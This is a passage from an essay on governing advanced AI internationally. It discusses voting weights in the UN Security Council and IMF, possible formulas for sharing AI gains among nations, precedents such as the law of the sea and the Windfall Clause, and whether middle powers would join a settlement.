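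In the original Security Council, the five permanent members had 98.7% of the power on this index, and the six elected members shared the other 1.3%. The elected members could block a decision if five of them refused to support it, but the index shows how little power a seat carried without a veto. It treats every order in which members might join a coalition as equally likely, although real alliances make some orders more likely than others, and it leaves out persuasion, money and threats.

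### When the weights are out of date

The main objection to founders' privileges is that they preserve the balance of power at the time of founding. Britain and France still have vetoes in the Security Council, while India, the world's most populous country, has no permanent seat. The Council's only enlargement, in 1965, added four elected members and raised the number of votes required from seven to nine. This reduced the permanent members' combined power on the Shapley–Shubik index only from 98.7% to 98.1%.

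All five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the Charter, so each can protect its own veto. The Australian delegation to the United Nations reported to Canberra that, in a debate in late 1946, Gromyko opposed every proposal for change. The Charter required the Assembly to consider holding a general review conference in its tenth year, but the members have never held one.

The IMF has adjusted more than the Security Council, though its largest member has kept its veto. In September 2026 the United States had 16.49% of the votes, according to *世行行長美國定、IMF總裁歐洲定 布雷頓森林體系裡中國拿到什麼* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site HK01. That share would have been too small for a veto under the original four-fifths rule, but the most important decisions now need 85%, so any share above 15% can block them. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions*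 (2026) says the United States chose to accept a smaller share so that others could join and it could contribute less, while protecting its veto.

China's voting power has grown much less than its economy. The Congressional Research Service puts China's share of world output at 3.6% in 2000 and 17.7% in 2024. According to HK01, China has 6.08% of the IMF's votes, slightly fewer than Japan, whose economy is less than a quarter of the size. At the World Bank, China's share is less than half of what it would be under the bank's formula, according to The Standard's *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply*. American and other Western officials have resisted a change, arguing that members do not agree on one and that China lacks transparency.

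Even agreed reforms can take years. The members approved a change in IMF quotas in 2010, but it took effect only in 2016, largely because the American president and Congress could not agree on it (Ranck and Smith, *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*). In 2023 the members agreed to raise every quota by half, which leaves each member's share unchanged. That increase was still waiting for Congress in October 2026 (IANS, *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*). The United States has also pressed the IMF and the World Bank to drop their work on climate change (Fitzgerald 2026, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*). A member whose consent is necessary for everything important can expect the others to listen to it on other matters too.

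Governments that disagree about quotas often describe what they want in the same words. Treasury Secretary Bessent wants a new formula that reflects members' relative position in the world economy. The finance ministers of the BRICS group, which includes China, India and Brazil, have asked for almost the same thing, according to TRT World's *BRICS finance ministers make unified proposal for IMF reforms*. But they want the formula to take account of purchasing power, which makes poorer economies look larger because their prices are lower. In the present formula, output counts for half, and two-fifths of that half is measured by purchasing power. The other half depends on trade and other flows across borders, how much these vary, and reserves. The IMF (2026) has adopted principles for a new formula, but they also discourage large changes to any member's share in a single review.

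A state that cannot get more votes in an existing institution can set up its own. China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016, and the Congressional Research Service reports that frustration over voting shares was widely seen as one of China's motives. The bank's most important decisions need three-quarters of the votes, and China holds 26.4%, so it can veto them, as the United States can veto the most important decisions at the IMF.

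The usual reply to the objection is that there would be no UN or IMF to reform without these privileges. This is convincing for 1945, since even Evatt, who fought the veto harder than anyone, did not think the UN could exist without it. It is a weaker argument for making the privileges permanent. Evatt regarded great-power leadership as a transitional phase and wanted a Charter that members could revise as conditions changed. But Dee reports that the Soviet Union would accept only a fixed Charter, and that the American delegation could not consider a treaty that others might amend after Congress had approved it. An expiry date on the veto might therefore have kept both countries out of the UN.

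Permanence is also part of what makes a veto valuable, because a state that expects to decline wants protection that does not shrink with its power. In the four-period example of a preventive war, the weakening state fought because its rival's promises would become worthless once the balance had shifted. A fixed veto can make such promises somewhat more reliable, as long as the rising state still needs the institution. If the rising state can easily leave, it will ignore the veto or build a new institution. Voting weights that closely follow power keep strong states in the institution but offer little to a state that is about to be overtaken.

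An AI body's voting weights would probably become outdated much faster than the IMF's did. The world's AI compute has recently grown 3.3 times a year. At that rate, it would grow nearly 400-fold in the five years between quota reviews, and small differences in national growth rates would change how countries rank.

### What could weight votes in an AI body

States designing such a body could base votes on compute, economic output, money or population, or give each state one vote. The table uses Epoch AI's compute shares for May 2025, HK01's output figures, and rough population shares.

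| Basis | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Economic output | 25% | 17% | 58% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 79% |
| One state, one vote | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |

Compute is the closest measure of what states would be able to do without a deal. If votes followed compute, the United States alone could pass anything that needed a two-thirds majority, and China could block a proposal only if the threshold were above 85%. China would have little reason to join unless it had a separate veto. Votes based on compute would also reward states for building more of it, even though the treaty would be meant to limit building. But they would give governments a reason to declare smuggled chips, since undeclared chips would earn no votes. Members would also have to decide who gets the votes for an American company's data centre in another country.

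Basing votes on financial contributions makes them easier to count and raises funds. It favours states that are already rich, but basic votes like the IMF's can reduce this advantage. Critics at Bretton Woods also pointed out that one quota did not have to determine a country's payments, borrowing and votes all at once. An AI body could likewise charge members by income and distribute access by need.

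Weighting votes by population is arguably fairest to people, and giving each state one vote is arguably fairest to states, but neither would give the United States much reason to accept binding decisions. Equal votes also require agreement on what counts as a state. Before the UN was founded, the Soviet Union asked for separate seats for all sixteen of its republics, and it eventually got two extra seats. Giving every state a veto, as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons do, lets any one of them block progress.

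A double majority avoids relying on a single measure. A proposal might need two-thirds of the votes by compute and the support of states with half the world's population. The United States would then keep a veto through its compute, but it would need partners among populous countries to pass a proposal. The IMF's rule for amendments similarly sets separate tests for votes and for members.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes an unusually specific voting rule for a joint AI project, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, which gave votes by investment. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half of it in equal shares and half by population. The remaining 23% would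 be for sale to other countries and to companies, though companies would have no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority. The most important ones, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders.

The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone and block any important one, but it would need at least five other founders to pass an important decision. It might be able to meet the two-thirds rule for votes by itself. If companies bought the whole 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and only the founders' rule would prevent it from passing important decisions alone.

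China would do badly under this plan. It is not a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept it as one. Even if China bought all of the equity on sale, it would have about 24% of the votes, too few to block anything. Forethought hopes that a state outside the project would be satisfied with cheap access to AI, a share of the equity and a promise to respect its sovereignty. A government that believed it could catch up would probably ask for more. The members would replace the treaty by 2045, or within five years of developing AGI if that came sooner. This avoids keeping the 2026 voting weights permanently, but the United States could be far stronger by the time of the new negotiation.

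A single voting rule may also be wrong for an AI body, because members have more to fear from some decisions than from others. Evatt's distinction between talking and shooting could apply to inspections. A great power might keep a veto over penalties but lose the right to block an investigation of its own data centres, much as the Yalta formula made parties to a dispute abstain from votes on settling it peacefully. If that power cheated and vetoed the penalties, other states could punish it only on their own, but they would at least know about the cheating. It is doubtful that the United States or China would agree to this, since investigations would also reveal their secrets to outsiders.

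Votes restrain a state only if it cannot take control of the machines. Forethought would put half of the project's data centres in the United States, so it adds physical safeguards. The founders would each hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could run it. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. If each leader could use a switch alone, New Zealand would have the same veto over the project's operation as the United States.

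## Dividing the gains among nations

Voting rules determine who settles later disputes, but not how much of the gains from AI each country receives. If the states postponed this question until after the treaty was signed, weaker members would have to trust whoever had the most votes when the gains were divided. They would have good reason to demand a formula before signing. The right formula depends partly on what the states are dividing.

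### What states could divide

Income is the most flexible gain, because recipients can spend it on whatever they need. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) points out that a country may value cash more than AI services of the same price. But states can easily stop payments or never start them. In 2023, only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid.

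States could also share access to AI systems, through finished applications, paid interfaces for software developers, or models that anyone can download. Markets already provide much of this access, and prices have fallen quickly. But in early 2025, a year of ChatGPT Plus still cost at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. Dennis and colleagues report that a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and lower prices would do little for them.

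A country with its own compute could train and run its own models, and foreign companies would have less control over that country. But chips are of little use without engineers, data and electricity, and the leading country cannot use the chips it hands over.

Shares in AI companies pay more when AI earns more, so they could insure a country whose workers lose their jobs to AI. A public fund would have to buy the shares early and guess which companies will profit. In *The Missing Institution*, an essay for the non-profit Windfall Trust, Yelizarova notes that the profits could go to AI developers, cloud providers, chipmakers or companies that quietly automate their own work.

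Finally, states could divide resources that nobody owns yet, such as metals in asteroids. Forethought imagines permits to capture some of the Sun's energy. Dividing such resources in advance would not reduce anyone's present wealth, but nobody knows what they will be worth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, and governments disagree about whether a company may own what it extracts there.

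### Six principles for the shares

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. They do not say how large each person's share should be. States could use at least six principles to set the shares, but each gives awkward results in some cases.

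A contribution rule would give each country a share in proportion to what it put in. The best argument for it is that frontier AI is expensive, and companies that expected to lose the proceeds would build less of it. But contributions are hard to trace. An American data centre may run Taiwanese chips to train a model on text from all over the world, using centuries-old mathematics. Counting compute would credit the whole model to the United States.

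Dividing gains by contribution alone would also let inventors keep everything. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, invented obstetric forceps. The family kept the forceps secret for more than three generations to protect its business, while mothers and babies who could have been saved died. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that major contributors may deserve larger returns, but reject any right to exclude everyone else.

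The argument for equal shares per person is that nobody chooses where to be born. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. But equal shares ignore both need and effort. A millionaire would receive as much as a refugee, and a country that had banned AI research would receive as much per head as one that had paid for it.

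A need-first rule helps the poorest before anyone else, on the grounds that a little money does far more for them. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. Even if these people had nothing, giving each of them $3 a day would cost roughly $900 billion a year, less than 1% of world output. This low cost makes the rule attractive. But if AI multiplied world output several times over, meeting basic needs would use a tiny part of the gains, and nations would need another rule to divide the rest.

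Equal shares per state fit the legal principle that all states are equally sovereign, and they give small countries enough to matter. The biggest problem is that populations differ so much. India and Tuvalu would receive the same amount, so each Tuvaluan would get more than 100,000 times as much as each Indian. Countries could also get a larger combined share by splitting up.

Dividing the gains according to bargaining strength gives each state what it could insist on, as Nash's rule does for two parties. Strong states have the least reason to reject or later break such a division. But this approach rewards threats, and a country with nothing to offer or withhold gets nothing, however poor it is.

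The last principle is compensation for risk. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) derives policy goals from the unusual features of superintelligence. According to the summary in *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, one goal is that people who are forced to take a risk should get a share of any reward. An AI catastrophe could kill anyone, so everyone would have a claim to a share.

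That claim is hard to price. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million. At that rate, exposing everyone alive to a 1% risk of death would call for about $130,000 per person, which adds up to roughly nine times the world's yearly output. Many people might also prefer that nobody took the risk.

### What rich states owe

Philosophers disagree about whether rich states owe the others a share as a matter of justice or only some help. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls argued that rich societies must help poor ones until they can support decent institutions, and that the duty then ends. He imagined two societies that start equally rich. One industrialises while the other prefers a more leisurely life, and decades later the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first to benefit the second, because each had made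 its own choice.

That example fits a country that could have invested in AI and declined, but it fits poorly when export controls kept a country from buying chips or when a country gave up the right to build advanced AI under the settlement.

In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Charles Beitz extended to countries Rawls's rule that inequalities within a society should benefit its worst-off members. Rawls had limited the rule to domestic justice, but Beitz argued that trade already ties countries together as a society ties its members. He also thought that people behind a veil of ignorance about their own country would agree to share natural resources, since no country earned the oil or ore beneath it. For AI, this reasoning would justify large transfers, though the leading country could keep more than an equal share if that incentive left the poorest better off.

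Thomas Pogge argues that rich states harm the poor by imposing trade and property rules that foreseeably keep them poor, and so owe them compensation. His proposed Global Resources Dividend would charge states a small part of the value of the natural resources they use or sell, and spend the money on the poor. States could charge for compute in much the same way.

Thomas Nagel's *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) is the most sceptical of the four. Nagel thinks citizens can demand economic justice from each other because they live under a government that coerces them and acts in their name. Outside that relationship, he recognises only a minimal duty to help people facing starvation or early death from preventable disease. An AI settlement might weaken his argument, because a body that forbids most countries to build advanced AI and sends inspectors to check compliance begins to resemble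 a government. Nagel could still answer that such a body acts for states, not in the name of their citizens.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh try to avoid this dispute by offering five separate arguments for universal benefit, so that someone who rejects one may accept another. This makes their conclusion fairly robust, but the conclusion is only that everyone should get something significant.

### One hundred units

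Suppose AI produces 100 units of gain a year. The leading state has 4% of the world's people and 70% of its compute, a rival has 17% and 20%, and all other countries together have 79% and 10%. These figures are illustrative but roughly match the positions of the United States and China.

Suppose also that without a deal, racing and sabotage would reduce the total to 60 units, which countries would collect in proportion to their compute. The leader would then get 42 units, the rival 12 and the others 6 combined. Reaching a deal would therefore produce a surplus of 40 units.

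| Rule | Leader | Rival | All others | Leader's amount per person, compared with the others' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By compute | 70 | 20 | 10 | 138 times |
| By population | 4 | 17 | 79 | Equal |
| Average of the two | 37 | 18.5 | 44.5 | 16 times |
| No-deal amounts, plus the surplus by population | 43.6 | 18.8 | 37.6 | 23 times |
| No-deal amounts, plus a third of the surplus each | 55.3 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 57 times |

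The leader expects 42 units without a deal, so it would refuse both a division by population, which gives it 4, and the average of the population and compute divisions, which gives it 37. It would accept the average only if failing to agree would destroy at least 47 of the 100 units. If failing to agree would destroy 40 units, the leader would accept a formula that gave population a weight of up to 42%, with the remaining weight on compute.

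The rival gets between 17 and 20 units under the first three rules, so it would have little interest in the choice if it cared only about its own amount. If it also cared about its position relative to the leader, it would push hard for the population rule, which gives it more than four times as much as the leader, whereas the compute rule gives the leader 3.5 times as much as the rival.

Both rules that start from the no-deal amounts leave every party better off than it would be without a deal. Dividing the surplus by population is perhaps the most promising of the five, because it reflects the leader's bargaining position and still gives the other countries more than six times what they would otherwise get. But it depends on the leader needing their consent. If the leader and the rival could avoid the race by themselves, the others might get no more than their original 6 units.

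The Global South outside China might start with a low share of the gains from AI. Yelizarova cites an estimate from the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, of which $1.7 trillion, or about 11%, would reach these countries. Such forecasts are very uncertain.

### Equal division as a focal point

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking pairs of people to claim parts of $100 without talking to each other. If their claims added up to more than $100, both got nothing. Nearly everyone claimed $50. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. People converge on it because each expects the others to, whether or not anyone has shown it is fair.

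An even split could help two powers of similar strength agree in time. Once either side asks for 53%, it has to explain why the share should not be 52% or 54%, and the haggling may outlast the time they have. An equal share is also easy to defend at home.

With almost 200 states, there is no longer a single way to divide the gains equally. Equal shares per person would give the leader 4 of the 100 units, while equal shares per state would give it about half a unit. Forethought's plan for a joint AI project uses both methods.

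The result of averaging depends on which measures negotiators include, so the method is less neutral than it seems. Adding equal shares per state as a third measure alongside compute and population would cut the leader's amount from 37 units to about 25. Each side would therefore argue for the measures that favour it, much as the US Treasury chose its IMF formula to fit the quotas it wanted.

### Whether a larger total makes generosity cheap

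A more hopeful argument is that these disputes will matter less if AI makes the total to be divided enormous. If the total grew from 100 units to 10,000, a leader with 70% of it could give away a tenth of its share and still have 6,300 units, ninety times the 70 it started with. The 700 units it gave away would be seven times the entire original total.

Bostrom and his co-authors call for "epsilon-magnanimity", named after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. They reason that many people's values have diminishing returns, so a tiny part of a vast total could satisfy them almost completely. Volvo did something similar on a smaller scale in 1959, when it let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt for free. According to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, the design has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

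Some of the things states want depend on how much they have relative to other states. Only one country can be the most powerful, and a state gains no advantage from an army ten times the size if its enemy's army has grown as much. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that insecure states ask who will gain more from cooperating, even when all would gain.

This objection is serious for gifts between rivals but weaker for gifts from both rivals to other countries. The leader's 70 units are 3.5 times its rival's 20. Giving the rival 10 units would cut that ratio to 2, while giving 10 to other countries would cut it only to 3. If both powers gave away a tenth of their shares, the ratio would stay at 3.5. A levy on all AI powers at the same rate would therefore remove much of the military reason for refusing to share, unless the money went mainly to one side's allies.

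Gifts of medicine and cash to households do little to change the balance of power, but gifts of chips could change it a great deal.

### The law of the sea

States have tried before to share wealth that did not yet exist. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed treating the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. The seabed holds lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, and many governments expected mining them to become very profitable. Only a few industrial countries had the technology, so developing countries wanted rules before those countries took the best sites.

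The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave them most of what they wanted. It created an International Seabed Authority with its own mining company, the Enterprise, and set demanding terms for everyone else:

- An applicant had to propose two sites of equal estimated value, and the Authority would reserve one for the Enterprise or for developing countries.
- Mining companies had to sell their technology to the Enterprise on commercial terms if it could not buy equivalent technology elsewhere.
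- Limits on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.
- Member governments had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine.

The conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it because the Reagan administration objected to the technology rules, the production limits, and an Authority in which other states could outvote the country most likely to mine. Britain and West Germany did not sign, and most other industrial states signed but did not ratify. Congress had already passed a national law in 1980 to license seabed mining.

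By late 1993 enough states had ratified the Convention for it to take effect a year later. Nearly all of them were developing countries, so the Authority would have started work without the states that had the money and equipment for mining. Governments therefore negotiated a second agreement in July 1994. It dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise. It also let groups of states with large interests in mining block decisions more easily, and guaranteed the United States a permanent seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Most industrial states then joined, but the US Senate has never approved the treaty.

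Most of the terms dropped in 1994 had required particular countries to provide capital or technology. The principle of common heritage survived, as did the reserved sites, which cost a mining company much less. This suggests that a majority of states can write generous rules but cannot make a technological leader pay for them. But the evidence is limited, because metal prices had fallen by 1994 and seabed mining looked a long way off, so neither side was giving up much. AI already earns a great deal, so concessions would cost the leaders more and be worth more to everyone else.

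Agreeing that the seabed belongs to everyone did not settle who gets what. In mid-2025 the International Seabed Authority had not finalised rules for commercial mining or for dividing the royalties. A few months earlier, President Trump had ordered officials to speed up licences for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law, bypassing the Authority. The Moon Agreement of 1979 applied the common-heritage principle to the Moon's resources, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

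The Convention contains a more exact promise in another article, which the 1994 agreement did not change. A coastal state that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site. In the sixth year it pays 1% of the value of production, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7%. An AI treaty could use a similar schedule, with rates that start low and rise automatically as the income grows.

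### The Windfall Clause

The best-developed formula of this kind for AI applies to companies. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become historically unprecedented. They suggest 1% of world output as the threshold for a windfall and offer these rates as an illustration:

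| Yearly profit, as a share of world output | Rate on profit within this band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band, so a company always keeps more by earning more. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest, for a total of $488 billion, or roughly a tenth of its profit. That is more than half of the $900 billion it would cost today to provide $3 a day for the world's poorest people.

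When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough profit to owe anything under these rates. They argue that American law would allow directors to sign, because the expected cost is low and the promise could improve relations with staff, customers and governments. The small payments in the second band would show that a company took the promise seriously before large sums were due.

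One weakness of the formula is that it would raise little if AI made a dozen companies very rich instead of one company extraordinarily rich. A single company that earned 2% of world output would owe 0.209% of world output, but two independent companies that earned 1% each would together owe only 0.018%. Yelizarova adds that companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits to stay below a threshold, and thinks the original version of the clause is probably insufficient.

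No major AI company appears to have adopted the clause. OpenAI came closest with its original structure, in which profits above a high cap would have gone to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap in October 2025 and gave the non-profit about a quarter of its shares instead. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a later legal paper, recommends making a clause harder to evade by stating the agreement's purpose in the contract and adding explicit duties of good faith. A court could then act against a company that followed the wording but defeated the purpose.

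The Windfall Trust grew out of the same idea. Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes its aim as a universally accessible global safety net for people who lose work to AI. More recently, CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls it a policy accelerator that helps governments prepare, which is a more modest role. The trust says that most governments are only beginning to engage with the problem.

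Yelizarova argues for a global dividend that would pay individuals directly, starting in the poorest communities. She compares two existing schemes. Alaska pays each resident about $1,000 to $2,000 a year from oil revenue, but the state can reduce the payments when its budget is short. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects their entitlement. People in poor countries would need something closer to the Cherokee scheme, because they could not vote out a foreign government that cut their payments.

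### Sharing AI without spreading danger

Draft AI treaties are usually much vaguer than the Windfall Clause. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have members work in good faith towards distributing the benefits of safe AI globally, but gives no formula. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that a joint AI project share its benefits "equitably" among members. Countries can easily agree to such wording, but it gives a poor country no specific sum to claim. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of help with civil nuclear technology has a similar weakness.

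Recent work on benefit sharing describes more specific methods. Governments could subsidise AI services abroad or pay for applications in health, farming and education. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as many software firms already do, though customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. A multilateral fund could collect money from AI companies and the states that host them. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and applications for development, which carry little risk. But they leave open whether larger schemes should divide the benefits equally among states, divide them by population or give priority to the poorest.

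The main objection to sharing the technology itself is that it spreads danger along with the benefits. A model that helps researchers design medicines might also help someone design a biological weapon. More developers near the frontier could increase the pressure to skip safety tests. The harm could cross borders and might be worst in poor countries, which have fewer resources to respond. Dennis and colleagues accept that the harm could outweigh the benefits.

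Developers can reduce this danger by keeping a model on their own servers and letting foreign users send it requests. They can then refuse harmful requests and cut off anyone who misuses it. Cloud companies could check whether customers are using shared compute to train a dangerous model. Sharing income instead of models or compute avoids the danger more directly, although a government that receives the money could spend it on chips.

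A company that controls access to its model can cut off terrorists, but it can also cut off a country whose government has displeased Washington or Beijing. A downloaded model is the most secure benefit for the country receiving it because nobody can take it back, which also makes it the hardest to make safe for everyone else.

A settlement might reduce this conflict by putting restricted access under joint control, so that no single state could suspend it. It could also combine access with income or company shares held outside the leading states. Recipients would then still have something of value if they lost access, and dangerous models would not have to spread without restriction.

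## Whether weaker states would join

A leading state's offer of access to AI is worth less if that state can cut off access later. Every government outside the United States and China would have to weigh this risk before signing a settlement. It could join the leader, accepting its terms and aligning with it. It could balance, resisting the leader by building up its own strength or forming alliances. Or it could hedge, cooperating with the leader while keeping up alternatives in case the leader turns hostile.

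*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* presents a draft treaty and assumes that a coalition led by the United States and China would attract nearly all other states. The coalition would offer them security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose sanctions if these were not enough. The two powers would need other states to join because a third country could probably catch up with the most advanced AI within a couple of years once its development was paused. But only the United States and China would start with seats on the Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI might get seats later.

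### Why states join, balance or hedge

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threats rather than against power alone. A strong state is more threatening if it is nearby, has forces suited to attack and seems to have aggressive aims. Walt studied alliances in the Middle East from 1955 to 1979 and found that states resisted a threatening power far more often than they joined it. Weak states without available allies were the most likely to give in.

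Randall Schweller objected in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that Walt had treated joining only as surrender to a threat. States also join a strong power to share in its gains. Italy, for example, entered the Second World War on Germany's side in June 1940, when France was close to defeat. A government that expects one country to win the AI race might sign a settlement early for the same reason, even if nobody has threatened it.

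G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) examines the choice from the leading state's side. The winners of major wars in 1815, 1919 and 1945 had an advantage that would not last, and weaker states feared that the winners would dominate or abandon them. A winner could reduce both fears by joining institutions that limited its own freedom. In return, it got an order that others accepted willingly and that might outlast its peak of power. This bargain appeals to a leader that expects to decline or would need large resources to coerce others. AI could weaken both motives by making a lead permanent and reducing the resources needed for surveillance and force.

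*The Essence of Hedging* (Cheng-Chwee Kuik, 2008) develops an account of hedging by comparing how Malaysia and Singapore responded to China's rise. In this account, a small state that cannot tell which power will prevail, or how it will behave, pursues policies that offset each other. It trades with the rising power and draws that power into regional institutions to benefit if relations go well. It also keeps other powers involved in the region and modernises its own forces to limit the damage if relations go badly.

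| Theory | Prediction for an AI leader's offer | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Walt | States accept a lead that seems benign, but resist together once the leader threatens them | Capable states with allies available move closer to a leader that is coercing them |
| Schweller | States that want more than they have join the likely winner for a share of the gains | Such states refuse large gains from a clear winner |
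| Ikenberry | States join more readily if the leader accepts limits it cannot easily remove | States join just as readily when the leader can change the terms at will |
| Kuik | Small states take benefits from both powers and avoid exclusive commitments while the outcome is uncertain | Small states commit to one power early although nobody forces them to |

Hedging is the hardest of these theories to test, because observers can apply the word to almost any mixture of cooperation and caution. The theories are also partly compatible, since a state might join for profit today and balance against the leader after the leader begins to coerce it.

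### What weaker states can withhold

The durations in this table are rough guesses. AI that speeds up research and construction could shorten most of them.

| Source of leverage | Main holders | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | The Netherlands, Japan, Germany | Several years, since only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines |
| Chip fabrication and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Several years, since TSMC's first plant in Arizona took over four years from announcement to mass production |
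| Minerals | China, and for particular minerals Brazil, Indonesia and others | A few years, until stockpiles, substitutes or new refineries make up the loss |
| Energy and sites for data centres | Gulf states, Malaysia, Canada | Until the leaders can build enough power plants at home |
| Markets | India, the European Union, Brazil | As long as AI companies need foreign customers |
| Votes and legitimacy | Nearly every state | Indefinitely, but only if the leader values consent |

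States that control chip supplies would have leverage that takes effect quickly. If a leader expected its compute to grow 3.3-fold a year, as the world's total has recently, a year without new chips would leave it with only 30% of the compute it had planned to have by then. But its existing chips would keep running, and if its rival lost supplies too, the leader might stay just as far ahead.

The leader can also retaliate. Neither ASML nor Taiwan could easily cut off the United States, because ASML develops and makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, under American law, and Taiwan relies on American support against China.

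Countries that host data centres weaken their bargaining position by competing with each other. Suppose a site is worth 12 units to the leader and costs the host 2 units in land, water and electricity. Two hosts bidding against each other would push the price down towards 2, but if they bargained together they could ask for up to 12.

Legitimacy has practical value, even if it sounds like the weakest of these levers. A treaty that forbids most countries from building advanced AI would be easier to enforce if their own customs officers and police looked for smuggled chips and hidden data centres. Singapore's law on strategic goods, for example, follows multilateral control regimes, including those of the UN Security Council. The trade ministry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* distinguishes these from controls that one country imposes alone. Singapore might therefore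 help enforce a settlement adopted through the UN when it would not help enforce an American rule. A leader able to find the chips by itself would have less reason to offer something in return for that help.

### Deals with both sides

Some middle powers, states with real influence but far less than the United States or China, want to bargain together. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that middle powers must act together because those without a seat at the table are on the menu. He said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that they would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (giant cloud companies).

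*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Alex Amadori and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more confrontational agreement. Its members would give up superintelligence themselves and put economic pressure on anyone who pursued it, including the superpowers. The pressure would increase as more countries joined. Starting the agreement would be difficult because the first few members would face the consequences of provoking a superpower without enough combined trade to change its policy.

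*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that weaker states pool their resources to build advanced AI. They would start far behind in compute. But even if their models never reached the frontier, a joint project might give them a tolerable alternative to the leading state's offer, which would help them negotiate better terms.

Most actual deals have been bilateral. The United Arab Emirates came closest to joining outright. G42, its main AI company, sold its Chinese holdings and began removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and that November the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi company. India gave up less. In late 2025 it accepted pledges of $15 billion from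 Google and $17.5 billion from Microsoft for data centres and related investment, while subsidising compute for Indian developers to train their own models.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, days after the White House published a plan to export complete packages of American AI technology. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Kazakhstan belongs to both the Chinese body and the American-led Pax Silica, so joining the former does not seem to require leaving the American camp. Kuik's account predicts this kind of dual membership, but it is weak evidence of Kazakhstan's loyalty to either side, because joining either body commits it to little.

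The UN gives weaker states the most formal equality but the least control over chips. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every member can take part, but neither body can make binding decisions. A month later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a UN meeting that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. Small states had ended up in much the same position at the 1945 San Francisco conference, with formal equality but little control.

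### The American chip rule of November 2026

American chip policy since 2025 is a fair test of whether the current leader binds itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. It sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to license some chips for China. Guidance from BIS (2026), dated 31 May, let legitimate data centres keep using chips they already had, but only "until further notice".

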